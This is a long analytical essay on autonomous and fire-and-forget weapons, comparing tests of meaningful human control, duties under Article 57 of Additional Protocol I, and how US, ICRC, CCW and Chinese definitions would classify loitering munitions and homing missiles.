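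The company's position supports this reading. The source who spoke to Janes said Perennial Autonomy does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. In September, however, Rozouvan said the Hornet had a system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Both descriptions could be accurate if operators normally approve an attack but sometimes let the drone proceed when the link is down.

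In November 2026, activists still said that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared only in select instances, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The activists want a treaty, so they have little reason to understate the problem. Their assessment would be hard to reconcile with 10,000 Hornets unless people approve most of the Hornets' attacks.

Where these drones operate matters as much as their software. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, writes that they can loiter along supply routes and attack convoys on long, lightly guarded stretches. Military convoys may share these roads with civilian traffic, and armies often use ordinary lorries. Training the software on Russian equipment won't help it much in telling military lorries from civilian ones if both are the same model.

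The price of a Tomahawk or a Brimstone discourages commanders from firing one into an area that might be empty. Price is much less of a restraint with these drones. A Hornet costs less than a tenth as much as a Brimstone, so a commander can afford to send many of them to search such an area.

### One drone under different orders

Anduril's Altius drones show why a list of weapons can't establish which ones are autonomous. Just Security notes that they could carry out an entire mission alone, but that operators reportedly approve each attack.

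Suppose that an army had a drone with these abilities and could set it up in any way it liked. Its class under the US rule would depend on its orders:

| Order | What a person has chosen | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only a vehicle that the operator has approved on screen | An individual target | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack any vehicle in the column that the operator has marked | A specific target group | Semi-autonomous |
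| Attack any matching vehicle in the area unless the operator intervenes | A class and an area | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Attack any matching vehicle in the area, with or without a link | A class and an area | Autonomous |

An inspector who took the drone apart would find the same camera, processor and warhead in all four cases. The difference might be a line in a settings file and a paragraph in the unit's orders. A commander under pressure could change both in an afternoon. American forces would still need the senior review, because the drone has a mode intended for autonomous attacks.

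An enemy can also jam the link during the flight, leaving a supervising operator unable to intervene. The drone might then go home, crash or continue attacking, depending on how someone configured it before launch. Since the 2023 directive dropped the separate rule on lost communications, this setting has become one of the most important choices a person makes.

### Bode and Watts's study of 24 loitering munitions

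Bode and Watts investigated whether weapons already in service had weakened human control before any treaty could regulate them. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions made by companies in ten countries and acquired by at least 16 states. For each weapon, they recorded public information on its flight, its targeting and its operator's role. They also examined the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine in more detail.

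The study found, from advertisements and other descriptions, that all 24 weapons seemed to have some automated navigation and at least eight had some form of target recognition. Most makers said that a person must approve each attack, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call it off. But many seemed to have a latent ability to attack without approval.

Fourteen of the 24 loitering munitions could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and the catalogue classes 13 as mainly anti-personnel weapons. Bode and Watts write in their blog post that companies advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The earliest loitering munitions attacked radars, so the purpose of these weapons has changed greatly.

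The post describes the 14 as having "anti-personnel target profiles", which could mislead. A target profile is what the software matches against its camera image, while a fragmentation warhead determines what an explosion does to people nearby. A soldier can steer a drone with a fragmentation warhead into a trench by hand. The figure therefore shows how many of these weapons forces could use against people, not how many could recognise a person and attack without an operator.

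Bode and Watts chose weapons partly because they came from leading producers or had seen combat, so the figure of 14 out of 24 can't be generalized to all loitering munitions. They also relied heavily on information from manufacturers, who may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to critics. They acknowledge this problem, and their account of STM's changing claims illustrates it.

Bode and Watts mainly argue that when states buy and use these weapons without discussing how much control an operator really has, they gradually set a precedent for what counts as acceptable. An operator near the front, with seconds to decide and a poor view, may approve whatever the software suggests. Bode and Watts worry that the human decision has become a formality, and that a force whose weapons have a latent autonomous mode will eventually use it to gain an advantage.

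Some later events support them. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called drones that attack without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". A Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, said at the time that "we have not crossed this line yet". Three years later Fedorov was defence minister, and within months Janes described Hornet drones that could find their own targets.

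But precedents can also strengthen control. STM rewrote its advertising because a reputation for autonomy had become embarrassing, and Perennial Autonomy says it deliberately keeps a person in the Bumblebee's attacks. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* treats the makers' statements as a sign that direct human control is a widely accepted principle. The study shows convincingly that the ability to remove the operator has spread, but it is less convincing on whether control over particular attacks has already declined, because public sources seldom reveal how operators behave.

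The best argument for onboard guidance is that it can make an attack more likely to hit the target a person chose. Without it, a drone that loses its link may drift off course or crash, as CSIS notes, and may still be carrying a live warhead. A drone that follows the marked truck will hit that truck more often. Horowitz asked Schneider why anyone would prefer an exhausted 18-year-old if a machine were better at hitting the specific target.

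This argument is persuasive when an operator has marked the target. But a drone that can finish an attack without its link will also finish one that the operator would have called off, for example because the targeted soldier has raised his hands. If the link is lost a kilometre from the target, the operator can't stop the attack during the last half minute or so. A jammed drone without guidance can't be called off either, but it will usually miss.

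The argument doesn't carry over to a drone that searches an area on its own, because nobody has chosen a particular target for the software to hit more accurately. Someone defending such a drone would have to show that it attacks the right class of object reliably enough on the roads where it flies. This requires figures on how often it hits the wrong vehicle, and neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published any.

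## Whether choosing a target before launch counts as meaningful human control

A crew that fires a missile it cannot recall is still subject to the law of war. The main text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The ICRC considers the rules discussed here to be customary law too, so they would bind every state.

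Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that is a lawful target only while an army is using it to carry soldiers to the front.

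The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers have to judge this beforehand from what they can foresee, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a violation.

Article 57 of the protocol also requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

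Suppose a crew watching drone video sees an enemy army lorry parked at a crossroads. The crew fires a missile that takes two minutes to arrive and has no data link. Near the end of its flight, its seeker will switch on and lock on to any vehicle of about that size. A minute after launch, the lorry drives off, a bus full of passengers stops in the same place, and the missile hits the bus.

### The duty to suspend an attack

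The crew chose a lawful target, and by the time they saw the bus they could do nothing about it. Whether they broke Article 57 depends on how one reads its duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only when people can intervene. The ICRC describes it as a duty to do "everything feasible", meaning whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Nobody can recall a missile that has no data link, so on this reading the crew did nothing wrong after launch. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an entry in its legal casebook, states more absolutely that an attack must be cancelled if it becomes apparent that it is prohibited. But the law can hardly demand the impossible, so the difference in wording probably matters little.

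Under the narrow reading, an army could reduce its legal duties by buying missiles without data links and not watching the target after firing them. Watching matters because the duty also depends on something becoming apparent to somebody. A crew that sends its drone elsewhere after firing has nothing to respond to, because it doesn't see the bus it would have seen had the drone stayed over the crossroads.

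A broader reading avoids this by applying the duty earlier, to the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it. The ICRC adds that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution, since the duty to cancel continues during the attack. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* says that armed forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. On this view, the duty to suspend an attack in effect limits how long a force may let a weapon operate without supervision.

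The ICRC was writing about weapons it defines as autonomous, and it does not count a missile as autonomous merely for locking on to a pre-defined target. But the duty to choose weapons carefully applies to every weapon, so the argument should also apply to the missile at the crossroads.

According to the ICRC casebook, what is feasible may depend on the target's importance and urgency, the available alternatives, the danger to the attacker's own troops and the need to save some weapons for later. The feasibility standard therefore does not set a fixed number of minutes. A laser-guided missile would have let the crew move the laser spot away from the bus. If using one meant keeping a soldier or an aircraft within range of enemy fire, a commander could weigh that risk too.

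The ICRC also argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, although lawyers disagree about this. If the ICRC is right, the user must, when activating the weapon, judge every strike it might make and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes over the whole area and period of its operation. Flight time therefore matters in the crossroads example. A crew whose missile arrives in ten seconds can see that no bus is near. If the flight takes two minutes, what the crew saw at launch is out of date by impact, and if a bus stands at the crossroads for one minute in every ten, there is about a one in ten chance that one will be there.

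The broader reading seems better, mainly because the narrow one gives crews a reason not to look. But it has to be limited to what the crew could foresee, or it would rule out every weapon that spends any time in the air. States disagree about whether the law requires a human judgment on each target, and some military lawyers argue that Article 57 does not.

The duties are less detailed for anti-ship missiles. Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, notes that for operations at sea or in the air, the protocol calls only for "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. He is certain that customary law goes further. Still, a crew firing at a lorry has clearer treaty obligations than one firing at a warship among merchant ships.

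### Five tests of human control

Many people in the debate want a standard of meaningful human control, either to clarify what these rules require or to add to them. States affirmed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of the standard have not agreed on what it requires.

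The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, proposed a strict version in 2014. A commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander must also take an active part, with enough time to think about the target and the likely side effects, and be able to abort the attack quickly. The crew at the crossroads may well have thought carefully, but they could not react to the bus or abort the attack. They would fail both of these requirements even if the lorry had never moved.

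The British group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" a year earlier. It asked for adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. It also wanted people to control each attack, though one attack could include several targets. The crew clearly took a positive action, but whether their information was adequate depends largely on what they knew about traffic at the crossroads.

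Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from existing military practice. They considered soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft they cannot see, ships' crews and automatic defences against incoming missiles. In all these cases, they found that people make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure they act lawfully. These are the first two of their three components of meaningful human control. The third is a weapon designed and tested for effective control and used by trained people. These requirements exclude someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, because that person knows nothing about the attack.

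Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept fire-and-forget weapons that nobody can recall, because a trained operator understands how the weapon will behave and what its limits are. The crew at the crossroads would meet this standard if they had good reason to think the missile would find either the lorry or nothing, but not if they knew that buses stopped there and that the seeker could not tell a bus from a lorry.

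This standard is sensible, but it is based on existing practice, so applying it is unlikely to reveal much wrong with that practice. CNAS, the Washington think tank that published the paper, was careful to present these points to states in April 2015 as a description of how people control weapons today. It did not say whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS, 2015).

A more philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. From this they derive two conditions:

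- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's work on knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal, and you leave the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serving for the match and turn off the television. This year's match resumes and he wins. Your belief that he won is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

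The missile has a similar flaw. It would attack any vehicle of the right size at the crossroads, so even when it hits the lorry, it is not tracking the fact that made the lorry a lawful target. By this standard, the crew lacks full control even if nothing goes wrong. People can fix the flaw without improving the seeker, because the condition also covers the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might use a separate lane. Similarly, an army could fire such missiles only at roads it knows are closed to civilians.

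They accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, because the weapon is doing what the commander wants. The rather odd result is that a crew indifferent to buses would have more control over this missile than a crew that cared about them. This makes sense if the purpose is to find out who is responsible, but it means an attack under meaningful human control can still be a crime.

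People can meet the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests some influence after it. A UN researcher whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote preferred "control" partly because "judgment" is more passive. Article 36 cared less about the wording and listed "appropriate" human judgment among the phrases that could express the same idea. The CCW's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both words and so does not resolve the disagreement.

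Varying the facts at the crossroads makes the tests easier to compare. In each version below, a well-trained crew that knows about the traffic selects the same lorry, and a bus then takes its place.

| Test | Road closed to civilians, no data link | Buses often stop there, no data link | Buses often stop there, crew can divert the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Fails | Fails | Passes, if video gives full awareness |
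| Article 36 | Passes | Probably fails | Passes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably passes | Fails on tracking | Passes |
| US "judgment" | Passes | Unclear | Passes |

The shot at the closed road fails only ICRAC's test. Under most of the other tests, the result depends on what else the crew should have expected to find at the crossroads. Selecting the lorry cannot explain the difference between the first two columns, because the crew selected it in both. Choosing a target in advance seems necessary for control over a weapon like this, but it is far from sufficient.

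Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* assesses time, geography and discernment, which comes closer to measuring what matters. If discernment means how well the weapon tells one thing from another, the missile does well on time and geography and badly on discernment. Time also separates two other positions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, would require a person to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks a commander can keep control by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets, even if nobody is involved when the weapon strikes. Asaro and Roorda might agree about a missile that flies for two minutes, but probably not about one that searches for half an hour.

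### Arrows, shells and bullets

Horowitz and Scharre write that the inability to abort an attack has been the essence of projectile weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger. Scharre had argued in 2014 that ICRAC's conditions, strictly interpreted, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult, including many to which nobody objects. If a medieval archer lacks meaningful human control because he cannot call back an arrow, the phrase does not identify what is new about a weapon that chooses its own targets.

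This is a good objection to ICRAC's test, but a weaker defence of every missile aimed at a known target, because the archer and the missile crew give up different things. At the CCW meeting in November 2026, the ICRC repeated a reply that it and others have often made. WFTV reported it as saying that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, whereas a bullet has a distinct and predictable path. In August, the ICRC (2026) had told states that human control over a weapon is meaningful only if the weapon is adequately predictable and reliable.

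A shell fired at the lorry parked at the crossroads would also have landed on the bus that replaced it, and the gunners could not have stopped it either. The shell and the missile would have behaved differently if the bus had stopped 300 metres down the road. The shell would have hit an empty crossroads, but the missile would have turned and hit the bus if the bus was inside its acquisition basket. Gunners can mark on a map roughly where their shell may do harm, while a missile crew has to know about everything in the basket that matches the target profile.

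That area can be much larger. If a shell is dangerous within 50 metres, it threatens about 0.008 square km. A basket of three square km, the size assumed in the earlier search-area calculation, is nearly 400 times as big. But the missile will home in only on something that looks like its target, whereas the shell may kill anyone within its circle. The shell could easily be the worse weapon in a crowded market, while the missile would probably be worse on a road with heavy traffic and few people on foot.

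The ICRC's contrast also misrepresents missiles that lock on before launch. If the seeker had locked on to the lorry before launch, it would have followed the lorry when it drove off, and the bus would have been safe. The missile's path would be less predictable than a shell's, but the object it hit would be more predictable, and the passengers' safety depends on the object. The ICRC seems to accept something like this, since it excludes locking on to pre-defined targets from its idea of autonomy. However, the ICRC (2016) had also noted that armed forces fire some missiles and torpedoes into an area, where the weapon's sensors and programming select the target. The missile at the crossroads fits both descriptions, because the crew pre-defined a lorry but gave the seeker only a size.

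Long flight times further weaken the comparison with old weapons. An arrow lands within seconds, so an archer who can see the target rarely needs to recall the shot. Cruise missiles may fly for hours, but mostly to buildings and other fixed targets. Past practice is therefore good support for counting a choice made before launch as meaningful control when a weapon flies briefly or does not search, but much weaker support when it searches after a long flight. Scharre and Sayler (2016) draw a similar distinction, separating out weapons that are free to select their own targets over a wide area.

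Horowitz and Scharre also say that requirements to abort or retarget a weapon after launch lack precedent in warfare. This is true of recalling a weapon, but states have long limited how dangerous a weapon may remain once nobody controls it. The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and it banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. Both rules addressed the risk of a weapon hitting something its user never meant to hit, without requiring anyone to recall it, and engineers could meet them with the technology of the time.

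A missile that destroys itself after a set time meets a similar requirement. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that any autonomous system is somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings trigger it, but that limiting its task, area and operating time makes the results easier to predict. Such limits give the crew some of the confidence a gunner gets from knowing where a shell will fall.

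### Who answers for a wrong match

Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, asks who will explain why an autonomous weapon struck a civilian bus. He explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that investigators normally look to the person who fired the weapon and the commander who gave the order. With a fire-and-forget missile, both are usually easy to identify, but it is harder to decide whether either is at fault.

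Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires some combination of knowledge, intention, ability and opportunity. Some forms of civil liability require little more than having caused the harm. If the crew had no reason to expect a bus, they have probably committed no crime, although their government might still owe the victims compensation. If they knew that buses stopped there every few minutes and fired anyway, their choice of a lawful target would be a weak defence.

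Some writers fear a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Not every accident without a culprit is a worrying gap, but a gap is more troubling when people could have prevented the harm and divided the necessary knowledge and duties so badly that nobody did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen. The engineers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept this duty but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training or experience. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, even though everyone may mean well.

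At the crossroads, the crew would believe that the seeker recognises army lorries, although the engineers would know that it responds only to size. More training could correct the crew's belief, and so could a rule that nobody may fire the missile without first seeing how it responds to a bus in a test.

The tracing condition also helps address the crew's inability to act at the moment of impact. We hold a drunk driver who could not brake in time responsible for the earlier choice to drink and then drive. Van den Hoven applies a similar idea to airline pilots, who rely on automatic systems to avoid collisions. Before pilots enter an environment that may lock them in, they should check, or have someone check for them, that it will let them do what they ought to do. A missile crew has a comparable duty to ask before launch whether it might need to stop the attack but be unable to. The broader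 reading of Article 57 supports much the same conclusion.

The comparison with the drunk driver is imperfect, because driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, whereas firing at an enemy lorry is not wrong in itself. Tracing the harm back to the launch therefore won't always show that the person who decided to fire was at fault.

Responsibility can also lie with several people. Horowitz and Scharre point out that one person may choose a target and another release the weapon, and that each should answer for their own part. For a wrong match, those responsible could include whoever wrote the target profile, whoever approved the missile after testing, the officer who set the limits on its search, and the crew that judged the traffic. Dividing responsibility this way is fair as long as somebody can work out which of them made the mistake.

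Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a crew chose a bad target or the seeker matched the wrong object. After an American anti-radiation missile hit the flats in Catia La Mar in January 2026, investigators could identify the missile but not what the crew had fired it at, so they could not tell which had happened. Without a record of the launch, the crew can always blame the seeker, and the manufacturer the crew. A force could solve much of this problem by recording, at the launching end, the selected target, the profile, the search area and the time of the last observation.

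### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that fears of a responsibility gap are misplaced, because people always make a chain of decisions before a force deploys a weapon. They also think that control is the wrong standard for machines that can do a lot on their own, because it assumes close human supervision, which gives up much of the machine's speed and depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam.

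They would replace control with command, similar to what Western armies call mission command. A commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. Machines would take orders in the same way. The researcher Kate Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different idea. She proposed directives that set out in advance what a machine may do in various situations, modelled on those that patients write in case they become unable to make decisions about their care.

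Devitt's comparison suits fire-and-forget weapons quite well, because in both cases a person gives instructions that may take effect when that person can no longer change them. Armed forces already use simple instructions of this kind, such as the avoidance zones a crew can set for an AARGM missile and the points where a Brimstone starts and stops searching.

Hepworth and Assaad's version would give the machine more freedom. They illustrate it with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

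The vehicle probably did the right thing, but the story is a poor guide to weapons. The commander set the limit to prevent delay, and breaking it slightly served that purpose too. At the crossroads, the limits on the missile's search are meant to protect people like the passengers on the bus. If the lorry has gone, the more the missile relaxes those limits to carry out the commander's wish to destroy a lorry, the more dangerous it becomes. The commander can also approve a detour afterwards, but approving a strike afterwards does not help the people it killed.

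Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand why a limit exists and who may face punishment for ignoring it. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust does not apply to machines as it does between soldiers. They would rely instead on testing, training and the existing accountability of the military unit as a whole. They are right that a chain of human decisions always exists, but tracing it only identifies who took part, including the engineers and crew who misunderstood each other about the seeker.

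The idea would work better for missiles if commanders let a missile do less than its orders allow but never let it widen its own search. For example, the missile could break off its attack when it finds two vehicles where the crew saw one.

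## How proposed international rules would classify these weapons

A duty to keep autonomous weapons under human control would apply to a homing missile only if the missile counted as autonomous. The main proposals for international rules define autonomous weapons differently, and the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 put off a final decision until at least 2028.

### The ICRC's definition and limits

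In its May 2021 position, the ICRC treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The strike begins when the weapon's sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will hit it.

A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. The Harpy easily does, because someone unknown to its crew triggers the strike by switching on a radar.

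The ICRC wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that apply force to people. It would allow others within limits on the type of target, the duration and area of use, and the scale of the attack. It also suggested keeping them away from civilians and having people supervise them closely enough to intervene. A Harpy crew could meet most of these limits by setting a small search area and a short search time, but nobody can intervene if the weapon has no data link.

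The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats both restrictions on targets. It proposes banning any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, and any whose target profile represents people. The first category closely follows the wording of the 1997 landmine ban. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons could be used without a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

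The other restriction would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would have little effect on missile forces, which already fire HARMs and Harpys mostly at such objects. It would affect drones that hunt supply lorries much more, because many of the lorries are civilian models used by an army. It would also have ruled out firing an autonomous missile at the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship that Britain was using for military cargo.

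### Identifying, selecting and engaging

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", wording that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept the elements in a draft known as the rolling text. A 2026 version, quoted by the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated" technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening.

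Delegations disagreed about the meaning of "identify", according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella 2025), a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Some took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, and others took it to mean developing the profile. On the second reading, a weapon would be autonomous only if it could set its own target profile. That would exclude the Harpy, whose crew loads the target radar frequencies, and nearly every other weapon in service.

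The chair restored the word in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, but added a sentence to close the gap, stating that a system still counted as autonomous if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets.

South Africa later proposed the wording "positively identify" to add an element of reliability. But the owner of a weapon that often mistook buses for lorries could then have argued that the rules did not apply to it, because it could not positively identify anything.

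The phrase "functionally integrated" was also awkward. Russia and France wanted the definition to cover components in separate places, and the chair eventually replaced the phrase with "operate together". Under that wording, a simple missile that cannot search for targets could be part of an autonomous system if software elsewhere chose its target and launched it.

### The exclusion for targets that people have determined

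Two sentences that follow the definition matter most for fire-and-forget weapons. Under the first, a system is still autonomous if a person has only designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, it is not autonomous if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets".

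Brazil told the group that the drafters wrote the second sentence to avoid covering fire-and-forget weapons, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 31 August session.

Pakistan pointed out that armed forces usually determine groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" could be a specific group, the second sentence of the definition would cancel out the first, and the definition would cover very little. The ICRC shared this concern and preferred "group of specific targets", so that each member would have to be specific. The chair rejected this wording, saying it would treat the members as individual targets and make the word "group" unnecessary.

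He dealt with the worry by recording how the group understood the phrase. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, he explained a few hours before the final meeting that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack does not qualify. This is very close to the Pentagon's 2023 definition and has the same problem when tanks scatter while the weapon is on its way.

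Norway had offered a stricter reading, in which a group of targets must be together in space and time, like a convoy moving down a particular road. A swarm sent after scattered tanks would then count as autonomous. Norway also thought the exclusion would not cover an operator who picked out three particular enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield. That seems odd, because this operator has chosen targets more precisely than one who picks a convoy.

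### The argument about time

Brazil thought the exclusion went too far in another way, because it would cover a weapon that personnel directed at one specific target and then left to search for hours or days while conditions changed. In Brazil's view, operators of today's fire-and-forget weapons have a better idea of the circumstances of the strike because the weapons fly so briefly. Brazil proposed excluding a weapon only if personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported this, arguing that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a system operates, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

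The chair then added "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion, and delegations spent much of the next morning trying to reword or remove it. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Israel wanted the addition deleted, arguing that a human who has determined the target has already made the critical judgment. Japan doubted that anyone could fix the exact moment in advance. Singapore said that nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do, and suggested that personnel need only take the "anticipated circumstances" into account.

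Israel's argument holds for the identity of the target but not for the people near it, who change during a long search. Singapore was right about the weather, but its wording would have added little because the law of war already requires commanders to consider the circumstances they expect.

China objected that the addition would bring in many non-autonomous weapons, because armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War without being able to determine the moment of engagement. Mines are an example, but a crew that lays a mine hasn't determined a specific target either, so the exclusion would not have covered mines with or without the new words.

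When the chair read out the expert group's understandings on 4 September, he covered capability, lethality and groups of targets but did not mention time. The safest way to classify weapons under the group's text is therefore by who determined the target, though a condition on timing would change the classification of some weapons.

### China's criteria and the campaigners' position

China's own criteria are far narrower. In a position paper for the CCW in 2018, it gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

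- enough explosive power, or other means, to kill
- no human intervention or control at any point in the task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects, with the weapon killing whatever the conditions and targets
- an ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect

China later used much the same list to describe the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon in service is. A Harpy without a data link arguably has the first three, but it attacks only the types of radar stored in its memory and does not learn. Such a ban would also achieve very little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

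China did not press the full list in the 2026 debate quoted here, but it sought two changes with a similar effect. It wanted to delete the sentence about potential targets because it considered the wording vague and thought it might cover missiles. It also wanted to describe autonomous weapons as designed to kill people. The HARM, the Harpy and the LRASM were designed to destroy equipment, so their owners could then have claimed that the rules did not cover them, even though people operate radars and sail in warships. The chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted wording about a weapon's purpose.

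Stop Killer Robots describes autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, as those in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines what the weapon attacks, when and where. According to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, the campaign wants to prohibit such weapons if they target people or if humans cannot meaningfully control them, and to restrict the rest. The campaign told the expert group that the draft definition was workable but that the elements as a whole were a "bare minimum".

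### Four weapons under four definitions

In the table, "in" means that a definition covers the weapon in that use, not that anyone proposes to ban it. The HARM has two rows because crews fire it in two different ways.

| Weapon and use | ICRC, 2021 | CCW expert group, 2026 | China, 2018 | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM fired at a transmitting radar | Out: the crew chose this radar and the seeker has found it | Out: the crew determined a specific target | Out: it cannot learn, and it attacks only radars | Probably out: a person chose the radar, though a sensor guides the missile to it |
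| HARM fired blind | In: nobody knows which radar will come on, or when | Probably in: planners chose a class, unless they had one known unit in mind | Out: it cannot learn, and it attacks only radars | In: whichever signal the seeker picks up determines the target |
| Harpy searching an area | In: the first matching radar to transmit triggers the attack | In: the crew determined only a set of potential targets | Out: it cannot learn, and it attacks only listed radars | In: sensor processing determines the target, time and place |
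| LRASM sent after one warship | Uncertain: people chose the ship, but how the missile recognises it is secret | Probably out: people determined a specific target, but it is unclear what happens if the ship has gone | Probably out: it is built to attack particular ships, and nothing public suggests that it learns | Uncertain: a person chose the ship, but sensors find it again |
| Drone following a vehicle its operator marked | Out: the software only follows the operator's choice | Out: the operator determined a specific target | Out: a person chose the target during the task | Probably out: a person determined the target shortly before impact |

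Only China's criteria exclude the Harpy. The other three definitions mostly agree with one another, and with the US rule on the Harpy and the marked vehicle.

The expert group's and the ICRC's definitions might give different results for a weapon that searches for a long time for a target somebody has chosen. Suppose a crew sends a Harpy after one battery that a drone has photographed, and the battery keeps its radar off for six hours. The crew has determined a specific target, so the expert group's exclusion would seem to apply unless it includes a time condition. The ICRC's definition probably covers the Harpy, because the crew knows the target but not when the attack will come, and the weapon still needs a matching signal to start the attack. The exception for pre-defined targets makes this arguable.

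The expert group's approach is also puzzling because, according to the chair, classification depends on what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. A HARM in a depot can carry out a blind search, and nobody has determined a target for it yet. If the exclusion applies to each attack separately, the missile may count as autonomous when lawyers review it but not when a pilot fires it at a transmitting radar. States could fix this by saying which duties apply to types of weapon and which to particular attacks.

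### Why states with large missile stocks care

The coalition against Iraq fired hundreds of HARMs in a day in 1991. For an armed force that can do this, a change in the definition could create new duties for the use of weapons it bought decades ago and cannot easily modify.

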